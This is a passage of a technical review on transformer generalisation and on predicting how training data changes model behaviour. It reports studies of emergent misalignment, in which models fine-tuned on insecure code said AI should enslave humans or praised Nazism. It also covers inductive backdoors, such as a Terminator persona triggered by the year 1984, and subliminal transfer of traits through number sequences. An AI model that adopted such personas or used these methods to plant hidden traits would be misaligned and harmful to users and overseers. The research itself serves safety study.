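| Finding the most frequent symbol | Yes | Median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training only up to length 10 |
| Copying symbols that are all different | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to length 40 |
| Copying strings of two repeated symbols | No | Failed |
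| Parity (is the number of 1s odd or even?) | No | No better than chance with 5 extra tokens |
| Addition | No | No better than chance with 5 extra tokens |

The best evidence for the conjecture comes from changes to the hard tasks. Zhou and colleagues rewrote addition with the answer's digits in reverse order, so that each step needs only the latest carry, and put matching marker letters before the digits, so that the model could find which digits to add without arithmetic on positions. A simpler program can solve this version. Once the training problems had more than 40 digits, most of the trained models could add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible chains of carries. Models trained with the markers but the usual digit order failed on such problems. Parity became learnable when the model wrote down a running result at each 1. Writing out intermediate steps made the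 model worse at finding the most frequent symbol, a task for which those steps require a more complicated program.

The conjecture was still informal, and failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn, because a large network with random starting parameters mixes many computations.

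Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, made the idea precise with C-RASP, a language in which programs count the positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. Their idealised learner chooses nearly the simplest transformer, by a measure they define, that fits a task perfectly up to length n/2. They prove that if the task has a C-RASP program, this learner is right at every length up to n, for large enough n. They also prove that parity, addition and copying arbitrary strings have no such program.

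Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Of the 17 simple formal languages they tested, 13 had a C-RASP program. The transformers generalised to longer inputs on those 13 and failed on the other four. The researchers chose the training settings partly by performance at lengths of 51 to 100, so only the results above 100 are a clean test. One of the four failures was on a task that requires finding the last symbol that isn't filler. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses this result to explain why transformers persistently make errors when recalling the most recently stored value.

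*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether a C-RASP program exists for any given language that a finite-state machine can recognise. The paper compares strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa with strings built from ab and aabb. The two languages look almost alike, but transformers generalise much better on one than on the other.

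The two languages differ in how far counting can check them. Suppose each a is a step up and each b is a step down. In the language with bbaa, every dip below the starting level must reach two steps below it exactly once. A program can check this by counting arrivals from above at each of the two levels, because the totals must match at every return to the start. In the language with aabb, a climb may reach two steps above the start once or not at all, so the totals need not match. As a result, the forbidden string abaababb has the same totals as the permitted string aabbaabb.

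The theory does not yet establish how much training is enough. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* that no computable formula gives a sufficient training length for every C-RASP task. They also discuss an apparent counterexample, parity for strings with at most k a's. A program for this task only has to list the even numbers up to k, yet transformers already fail to generalise at k = 50. They note that the program gets longer as k grows, and their upper bound on the number of training strings needed grows exponentially with k. For checking whether a string has more than k a's, the bound grows only polynomially, and transformers do well.

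This is a plausible explanation, but an upper bound on how many strings suffice doesn't imply that fewer would fail. The learner in the theory also searches through all possible programs instead of using gradient descent. And if any failure can be blamed on too little data, the conjecture becomes harder to refute.

Most of these experiments used small transformers trained from scratch on artificial tasks. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested a pretrained model, Gemma 2 2B, on sums of numbers with one to eight digits. The model was more accurate when the longer number came first, and for some pairs of lengths the order changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Sun also measured how much each internal connection mattered for each pair of lengths. The pairs fell into about five groups, and accuracy dropped sharply between some of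 them. The model therefore seems to add numbers of different lengths in partly different ways. This is a correlation in one small model, but it suggests developers could look for such changes of method as a warning sign on unfamiliar inputs.

### "A is B" without "B is A"

Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse in 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as Daphne Barrington directing the film "A Journey Through Time". When the training sentences gave the description before the name, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%. The models could readily reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so the problem lies in how training stores facts.

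Zhu and colleagues explained this in 2024 by analysing training in simplified models. In one of them, the score for token B after token A is x_A·Θ·y_B, where x and y are fixed vectors for the tokens and Θ is a matrix that the model learns. A gradient step on "A, then B" changes Θ mainly by adding a multiple of x_A y_Bᵀ. This raises the score for B after A, but it changes the score for A after B only in proportion to

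(x_B·x_A)(y_B·y_A)

If the vectors are random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions, each of these products is typically about 0.03 in magnitude. The reverse score therefore changes about a thousandth as much as the forward score, and it is as likely to fall as to rise. A model that stores the fact in both directions would have the same loss on text that contains only one direction as a model that stores only that direction, so the loss does not steer gradient descent towards storing both.

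The explanation came after the discovery, but it implies that training on both orders should help. Golovneva and colleagues found in 2024 that adding reversed copies of the training text greatly reduced the problem.

GPT-4o still showed the asymmetry. In 2025, Nie and colleagues reported that it could give the next line of a well-known Chinese poem in 83% of cases but the previous line in only 34%. A correct answer to a reversed question is weak evidence that current assistants no longer have the reversal curse, because their training text may contain the fact in both orders. They may also be able to search for the fact, or think of candidates and check each one in the forward direction.

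### Average correctness and exact correctness

György and colleagues argue that these failures follow from statistical learning's goal of low average loss over a distribution. Developers of general-purpose systems do not know which inputs will come up, so for reasoning tasks they should aim for *exact learning*, minimising the loss on the worst possible input. A model that fails on one input in a million has an average error of 0.000001 and a worst-case error of 1. Doing well in the worst case is the same as doing well on every possible distribution of inputs, so good results on a fixed list of benchmarks do not show that a model has learned exactly.

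They cite an experiment in which transformers solved reasoning problems perfectly on new examples from the training distribution but did no better than chance on the same kind of problem from another distribution. They also prove that, unless the training distribution suits the task, a learner with no built-in preference among the inputs can need an enormous number of examples to find the exact rule, even when the rule is just the sign of a weighted sum of yes-or-no inputs. The result applies to transformers trained by gradient descent.

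A reasonable objection is that people reason usefully without being exact, and György and colleagues concede that practical use may not strictly require correctness on every input. Their case for exactness is stronger for long chains of reasoning. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 1,000 steps is free of errors only 37% of the time.

A language model can also pass work to a calculator or a proof checker, so that only the tool has to be exact. This works well once a problem is stated formally, but the model still has to translate the user's words into a formal statement, and a proof checker can't detect whether that statement is what the user meant.

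György and colleagues acknowledge that newer models often fix reported failures, but doubt that the improvements are fundamental, because people keep finding new failures of the same kind. We would expect the same pattern if failures were becoming steadily rarer, so it does not show that statistical training can't make them rare enough.

Exact learning has practical difficulties too. No finite set of tests can confirm that a model is right on every input. Zetzsche and colleagues show that some tasks can be learned exactly from examples, but their method searches through all programs up to a known size, and the number of examples it needs may grow exponentially with the size of the program. Exact learning also makes sense only where rules define the right answer. György and colleagues accept that it is out of reach for tasks such as image recognition, where only examples define what is correct.

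## Predicting what a change in training data does to behaviour

Developers shape a model's behaviour mostly by choosing its training examples. If they could calculate the effect of a new set of examples, they could reject a bad set before training on it. But training on a few thousand examples about one subject can change a model's answers on subjects that don't appear in them, and these changes have repeatedly surprised researchers.

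### Fine-tuning on insecure code

The best-known case is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe experiments they first released in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the answer did not mention.

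On new coding requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models such as GPT-3.5. Because the researchers selected the questions, these rates do not measure how often ordinary users would see such answers.

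Three control datasets did not have this effect:

- similar requests, answered with secure code
- the same insecure code, given to users who had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching
- harmful requests, answered with compliance, which train a model to stop refusing

The second control is the most informative because it changes only the request and keeps the code the same. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content.

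Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports also produces broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues found the same effect with 14,927 number sequences, which they generated by instructing GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned". They removed this instruction before fine-tuning, but the sequences often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. The resulting models misbehaved most when the test questions had the same format as the training prompts. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested the effect of format directly by rewriting advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

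The effect is also less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. In their runs it appeared after the model had almost finished learning the narrow task, so they recommend stopping training early. Betley and colleagues doubt that this would work, because the model they tracked was still improving at the coding task when the misalignment appeared. Differences in models, datasets and scoring make such disagreements hard to settle. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore tests eight open models on thirteen datasets with a single procedure and separates misaligned answers from incompetent ones.

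There is no good evidence that anyone predicted emergent misalignment. Betley's team found it by accident. According to Soligo and colleagues (2026), experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict the result. Betley and colleagues cite this surprise as a sign that the field is far from a mature science of alignment.

### Why training finds the broad solution

At least two functions fit the training examples equally well. One writes insecure code but is otherwise normal, and the other is malicious in general. Which one the model learns therefore depends on inductive bias.

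In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) explain emergent misalignment by what the model learned in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, then looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data. Ten of these strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better.

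On this account, pretraining teaches a model to represent many kinds of character, because human text contains them. Amplifying a malicious character lowers the loss by making each insecure answer more probable, but the model also takes on the character's other habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activates such persona features in open models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Amplifying a single feature caused misalignment in up to 62% of answers.

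A calculation with the minimum-norm rule from linear regression shows how this could favour the broad solution. Suppose a general feature for harmful intent has strength a on every prompt, and a feature for insecure code has strength b on coding prompts only. Fine-tuning has to produce a total shift of 1 on coding prompts. The smallest weights that do this are a/(a² + b²) for the general feature and b/(a² + b²) for the narrow one. On all other prompts, the shift is then

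a²/(a² + b²)

If the general feature is three times as strong as the narrow one, 90% of the shift carries over to unrelated prompts, compared with 10% if it is a third as strong. The comparison with linear regression is reasonable because of the evidence that fine-tuning is close to lazy training, although the match is not exact. In this picture, the inductive bias of fine-tuning comes largely from pretraining, which determines how strong each feature is.

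Soligo and colleagues measured a similar preference in real models. Ordinary training did not produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. They found this narrow solution only by penalising changes in the model's answers on other subjects. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one for a parameter change of the same size, and random noise in the parameters raised its loss less. The first result resembles the preference for small weights, and the second resembles the preference for solutions with a low learning coefficient. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong examples of runs that reduced broad misalignment without raising the loss. This is consistent with a strong bias towards the general solution, although they tested only one narrow fine-tuning task this way.

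Another proposal is that all emergently misaligned models share a single direction in their internal activity. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that directions from different datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Li and colleagues found that the similarity depends on the format of the data. In the open model Olmo, the direction for medical advice had a similarity of 0.77 with the direction for financial advice, but −0.04 with the one for insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

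Li and colleagues also reject the persona account, because a model prompted to play an evil character is evil on every subject, whereas a fine-tuned model is worst on prompts similar to its training data. This is good evidence against a complete switch of character, but fine-tuning could still partly amplify features that represent such a character. OpenAI's results fit this weaker version of the account, since different datasets activated different mixtures of the ten features and led to different kinds of misbehaviour.

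These explanations all came after the discovery, but the persona features can give some early warning. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the tests found no misaligned answers. Misalignment appeared once 25% to 75% of the data was bad, depending on the subject. A developer could therefore detect the risk before the behaviour appears, but only after training at least one model on the data.

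The same OpenAI team reversed the misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) advises caution about such quick repairs. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to be enough, but this was largely because the responses differed in length. When the lengths were equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair.

### Old bird names and a good Terminator

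Emergent misalignment is one of several surprising generalisations from narrow data. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported others in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*. They fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species, and it then behaved on other subjects as if it were the 19th century. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

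Another dataset contained 90 personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each detail was harmless and did not identify Hitler by itself, but the fine-tuned model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned. In a third experiment, a model was trained on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the first Terminator's murderous goals, which were not in its training data.

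The persona account also extends to these cases. The model could fit the bird names equally well by speaking as someone from the 19th century or as a modern assistant that uses old-fashioned bird names. But a pretrained model already has a detailed representation of the 19th-century speaker, while the other combination is unlikely in human text. By then the researchers understood the pattern well enough to design datasets that would produce a chosen persona. This is a forecast of which persona will appear, but not of how often the behaviour will appear or which other models will show it.

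### Traits carried by meaningless numbers

A person reading the bird names or the insecure code might guess what the examples had in common, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) changed a model's behaviour with data that had no apparent connection to the change. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same model, on the rest. With GPT-4.1 nano, the share of answers naming the owl as a favourite animal rose from 12% to over 60%. They called this *subliminal learning*.

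They also proved a theorem about it. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same parameters, and the teacher takes one small gradient step on some task. If the student then takes one small gradient step to imitate the teacher's outputs on any inputs, that step does not move the student away from the teacher.

The proof is short for squared loss. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's parameters, and let J be the table of how much each output changes with each parameter. The teacher's outputs have then changed by about JΔ. Because the student still has the original parameters, JΔ is also the gap between its outputs and the teacher's. A gradient step with learning rate η changes the student's parameters by

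s = ηJᵀJΔ

The overlap of this step with the teacher's is

Δ·s = η|JΔ|²

which cannot be negative, because it is η times a squared length. The teacher's change was a step downhill on its own task, so the student's step also lowers the loss on that task, or at least does not raise it to first order. The inputs need not have anything to do with the task.

The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Suppose a model has two parameters and one output, which changes by 1 per unit of the first parameter and by 2 per unit of the second. If the teacher has raised only the first parameter, by 0.1, and η is 0.1, the student raises the first by 0.01, a tenth of the teacher's change, and the second by 0.02, though the teacher left it unchanged.

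If the student starts with different parameters, the proof fails. The gap between the outputs then reflects every difference between the two networks as well as Δ, and the overlap can have either sign. Cloud and colleagues tested this with small networks for recognising handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the set-up, in which each network has its outputs for the digits and extra "ghost" outputs that play no part in the teacher's training. The student learns to copy the teacher's ghost outputs on images of pure noise, without any digit images or labels.

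The student recognised more than half of the test digits when it had the same starting weights as the teacher, but did no better than chance (10%) when its starting weights were different. Similarly, number sequences usually did not transmit traits between different language models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that the teacher encodes its preference in numbers almost as a random network would, so only a student with the same internal structure can decode them. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers destroys the effect.

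The theorem covers a single step, whereas real training takes many. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that a teacher further from the starting weights gives a stronger signal, but the student may recover less of the change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) repeated the digit experiment and measured whether each imitation step also improved digit recognition. About 78% of the steps did, but the gradients for imitation and digit recognition were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. Over many steps, these small gains brought the student to an average accuracy of 55%, ranging from 26% to 76% across runs.

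In language models, the effect depends on details that are not in the theorem. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Like SubLoRA, LoRA changes each weight matrix only by adding the product of two thin matrices, whose width is called the rank. In Qwen2.5-7B, a love of cats transferred best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64. Neither transferred when all the parameters were trained.

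The system prompt also affected the result. One student was fine-tuned at rank 32, with Qwen's default system prompt, on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers. Without the prompt, the share fell to 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in three language models with full fine-tuning. Plain gradient descent also produced no transfer, although Adam did at about the same loss. These results are consistent with the theorem, which allows the effect to be negligible. But plain gradient descent on all the parameters is the case closest to the proof, so the theorem is a poor guide to when a language model will pick up a trait. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear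 why its models show the effect so reliably.

### Influence functions

Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning concern whole datasets. *Influence functions*, an older method from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the effect of a single training example. Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n examples. Giving one example z slightly more weight shifts the minimum by an amount proportional to −H⁻¹∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Removing z means reducing its weight by 1/n, so the loss on a test example changes by about

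(1/n) ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

For example, the number that minimises the average of ½(θ − z)² over the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 is their mean, 4. H is 1, and the gradient on the last point is 4 − 10 = −6. The estimated change from removing this point is −6/4 = −1.5, so the estimated new mean is 2.5. The true mean of the other three is 2. The estimated change is three-quarters of the true change, and with 1,000 points it would be 99.9%.

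The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the loss curves upward in every direction there, and that the change in the data is small. The first two assumptions usually fail for neural networks. Developers stop training before it reaches a minimum, and the loss is flat in many directions, so H has no inverse unless the researcher adds a constant to its diagonal. Bae and colleagues found in 2022 that the estimates for neural networks often agree poorly with the results of retraining from scratch. The estimates agree much better with the results of adjusting the trained network to the removal of data, with a penalty for moving far from its current parameters and predictions.

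Grosse and colleagues (2023) approximated H to apply the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In larger models, the most influential passages were related to the answer by theme more than by shared words. Influence fell to almost nothing when the key phrases came in the opposite order, which fits the reversal curse. But the team did not retrain the large models to check the estimates, so for these models the estimates are a way of forming hypotheses about finished training runs.

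### Differentiating through training

Newer methods avoid the assumption about a minimum by treating the entire training run as one long calculation. Give each training example a weight wᵢ, normally 1. The starting parameters, the order of the batches and all other random choices stay fixed, so the model's final output f on a given query depends only on the weights. Software can then compute the derivative ∂f/∂wᵢ, the *metagradient*, by working backwards through every training step. The predicted output after removing a set S of examples is

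f − Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ, summed over the examples in S

Suppose a single parameter starts at 0, and each step moves it halfway to the next data point. With the points 2 and 4, it goes to 1 and then to 2.5. The metagradients are 0.5 for the first point and 1.5 for the second, which has more influence partly because it comes last. Subtracting the first metagradient from 2.5 correctly predicts that removing the first point gives 2. Subtracting both predicts that removing both points gives 0.5, but the true result is 0, because subtracting them ignores how the two steps interact.

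Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) report in *MAGIC* that such estimates predict the effect of removing training data almost perfectly, for language models as well as image classifiers. This is partly because MAGIC predicts what one particular run would have produced with different data. Most earlier methods tried to predict the average result over many random seeds, and single runs vary around that average. A developer who also changes the seed will see this variation again.

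*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) computed metagradients for models with up to 2 billion parameters. The method works only if small changes in the weights have smooth effects on the result, so the researchers had to modify the training procedure to make them smooth. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), one metagradient takes about as much compute as the training run. Each metagradient can predict the effect of removing any set of training examples, but only on one test question. Computing metagradients one at a time for 1,000 test questions would therefore take about as much compute as 1,000 training runs.

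Researchers have checked these forecasts of retraining against actual retraining. But the forecasts require one complete training run on the data, so a developer cannot use them to find out whether a dataset is dangerous before first training on it.

### Susceptibilities

Singular learning theory leads to a related estimate. It replaces the single trained network with the *posterior*, the weighting of parameter settings that the theory's Bayesian learner reaches after n examples. Let φ be some property of the network and L its loss on the original data, and suppose that other data, on which the loss is L′, replace a share h of the training distribution. The *susceptibility* is the rate at which the average of φ changes with h. Apart from a scaling factor that varies between papers, it is

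d⟨φ⟩/dh = −n Cov(φ, L′ − L)

The covariance is taken over the posterior for the unchanged data, so researchers can estimate it without retraining. They use the same kind of random walk around a trained network that they use to estimate the learning coefficient.

Suppose the posterior divides its weight equally between two solutions, A and B, and φ is 1 for A and 0 for B. On the new data, A's loss is 0.02 lower than on the original data and B's is 0.02 higher. The covariance is −0.01, so with 10,000 examples the average of φ increases at a rate of 100 per unit of h. If 0.1% of the data is replaced, the method predicts that A's share will rise from 50% to 60%, close to the exact answer of 59.9%. The method is accurate only for small changes. If 1% is replaced, it predicts a share of 150%, which is impossible, whereas the exact answer is 98%.

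If the posterior were bell-shaped, the formula would reduce to the influence function. Susceptibilities should therefore suit neural networks better, because their losses are not bowl-shaped. Like the rest of the theory, though, susceptibilities assume that gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning. In *Structural Inference* (2025), φ measures how the loss varies when only one part of the network changes, and the susceptibility is roughly the rate at which that part's learning coefficient changes as the data changes. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) measured this susceptibility for each of the 16 attention heads in a 3-million-parameter model.

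*Patterning* (2026) uses the relation in reverse, to find the change in data that should produce a desired change in the network. In a small language model, reweighting the training text in this way sped up or delayed the formation of induction heads. In a bracket-matching task, several algorithms fitted the training examples perfectly, and the choice of data determined which one the network learned. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) extends the method to preference data for reward models and aims to remove the models' biases.

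The bracket experiment is closer than most to what AI safety researchers want from the theory, because it involved choosing between solutions with equal training accuracy and predicting which one would result. However, it used a tiny network and an artificial task.

### Forecasts before the first run

A few methods are meant to predict a dataset's effect before anyone trains on it. Li and colleagues ran the original model on the training prompts and 822 test prompts, and measured how far its internal activity on each test prompt was from its average on the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, test prompts closer to this average drew more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malicious answers. Li and colleagues used the best layer of each network and groups of up to 20 prompts, which probably makes the correlation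 look stronger. The method also predicts only which prompts will be worst affected, not whether a dataset will cause misalignment at all.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast subliminal effects. They averaged the original model's internal activity over the training examples and added the average to its activity while it answered test questions. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite, in percent.

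| Trait in the training data | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two predictions are good, the third has the right direction but misses most of the change, and the fourth has the wrong direction. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried a range of strengths for the added activity and used the best result as the prediction. If they chose the best result by comparing it with the known outcome, the method would do worse as a true forecast. On the panda data, the method took about 18% as much computing time as fine-tuning.

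Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of forecasting in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery and deception. For each combination of model, dataset and misbehaviour, a forecaster gave the probability that fine-tuning would clearly increase the misbehaviour. The test used the five most capable models and datasets that were not involved in building the forecaster. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a case where misbehaviour clearly increased received a higher forecast than a case where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5.

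| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model to be fine-tuned, forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 |
| Best of the 17 language models asked directly | 0.653 |
| Open model trained on the forecasting task | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with four extra measurements | 0.785 |
| Simple statistical formula with the same four measurements | 0.801 |

Two of the measurements are how often this kind of misbehaviour appeared in earlier runs and how often the original model already shows it. The other two are a language model's ratings of how strongly the data encourage this misbehaviour and how strongly they encourage misbehaviour in general. The formula relies almost entirely on the general rating, so most of its accuracy comes from detecting data that look broadly corrupting.

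The formula's probabilities are modestly more accurate than a constant forecast. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always forecasting 22% would give an average squared error of about 0.17, compared with 0.134 for the formula. The researchers also scored misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from ordinary chat data, the resulting models did better on such questions, but it was unclear whether they behaved better in open conversation.

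Unlike most explanations of emergent misalignment, these forecasts could have been proved wrong, and they did clearly better than chance on new models and new data. However, they extrapolate from earlier runs of the same kind, which makes them closer to a scaling law than to a theory of inductive bias. All the runs used supervised fine-tuning on datasets of about 1,000 examples. The forecaster depends on a language model identifying what is wrong with the data, so it would probably miss a preference for owls carried by a list of numbers.
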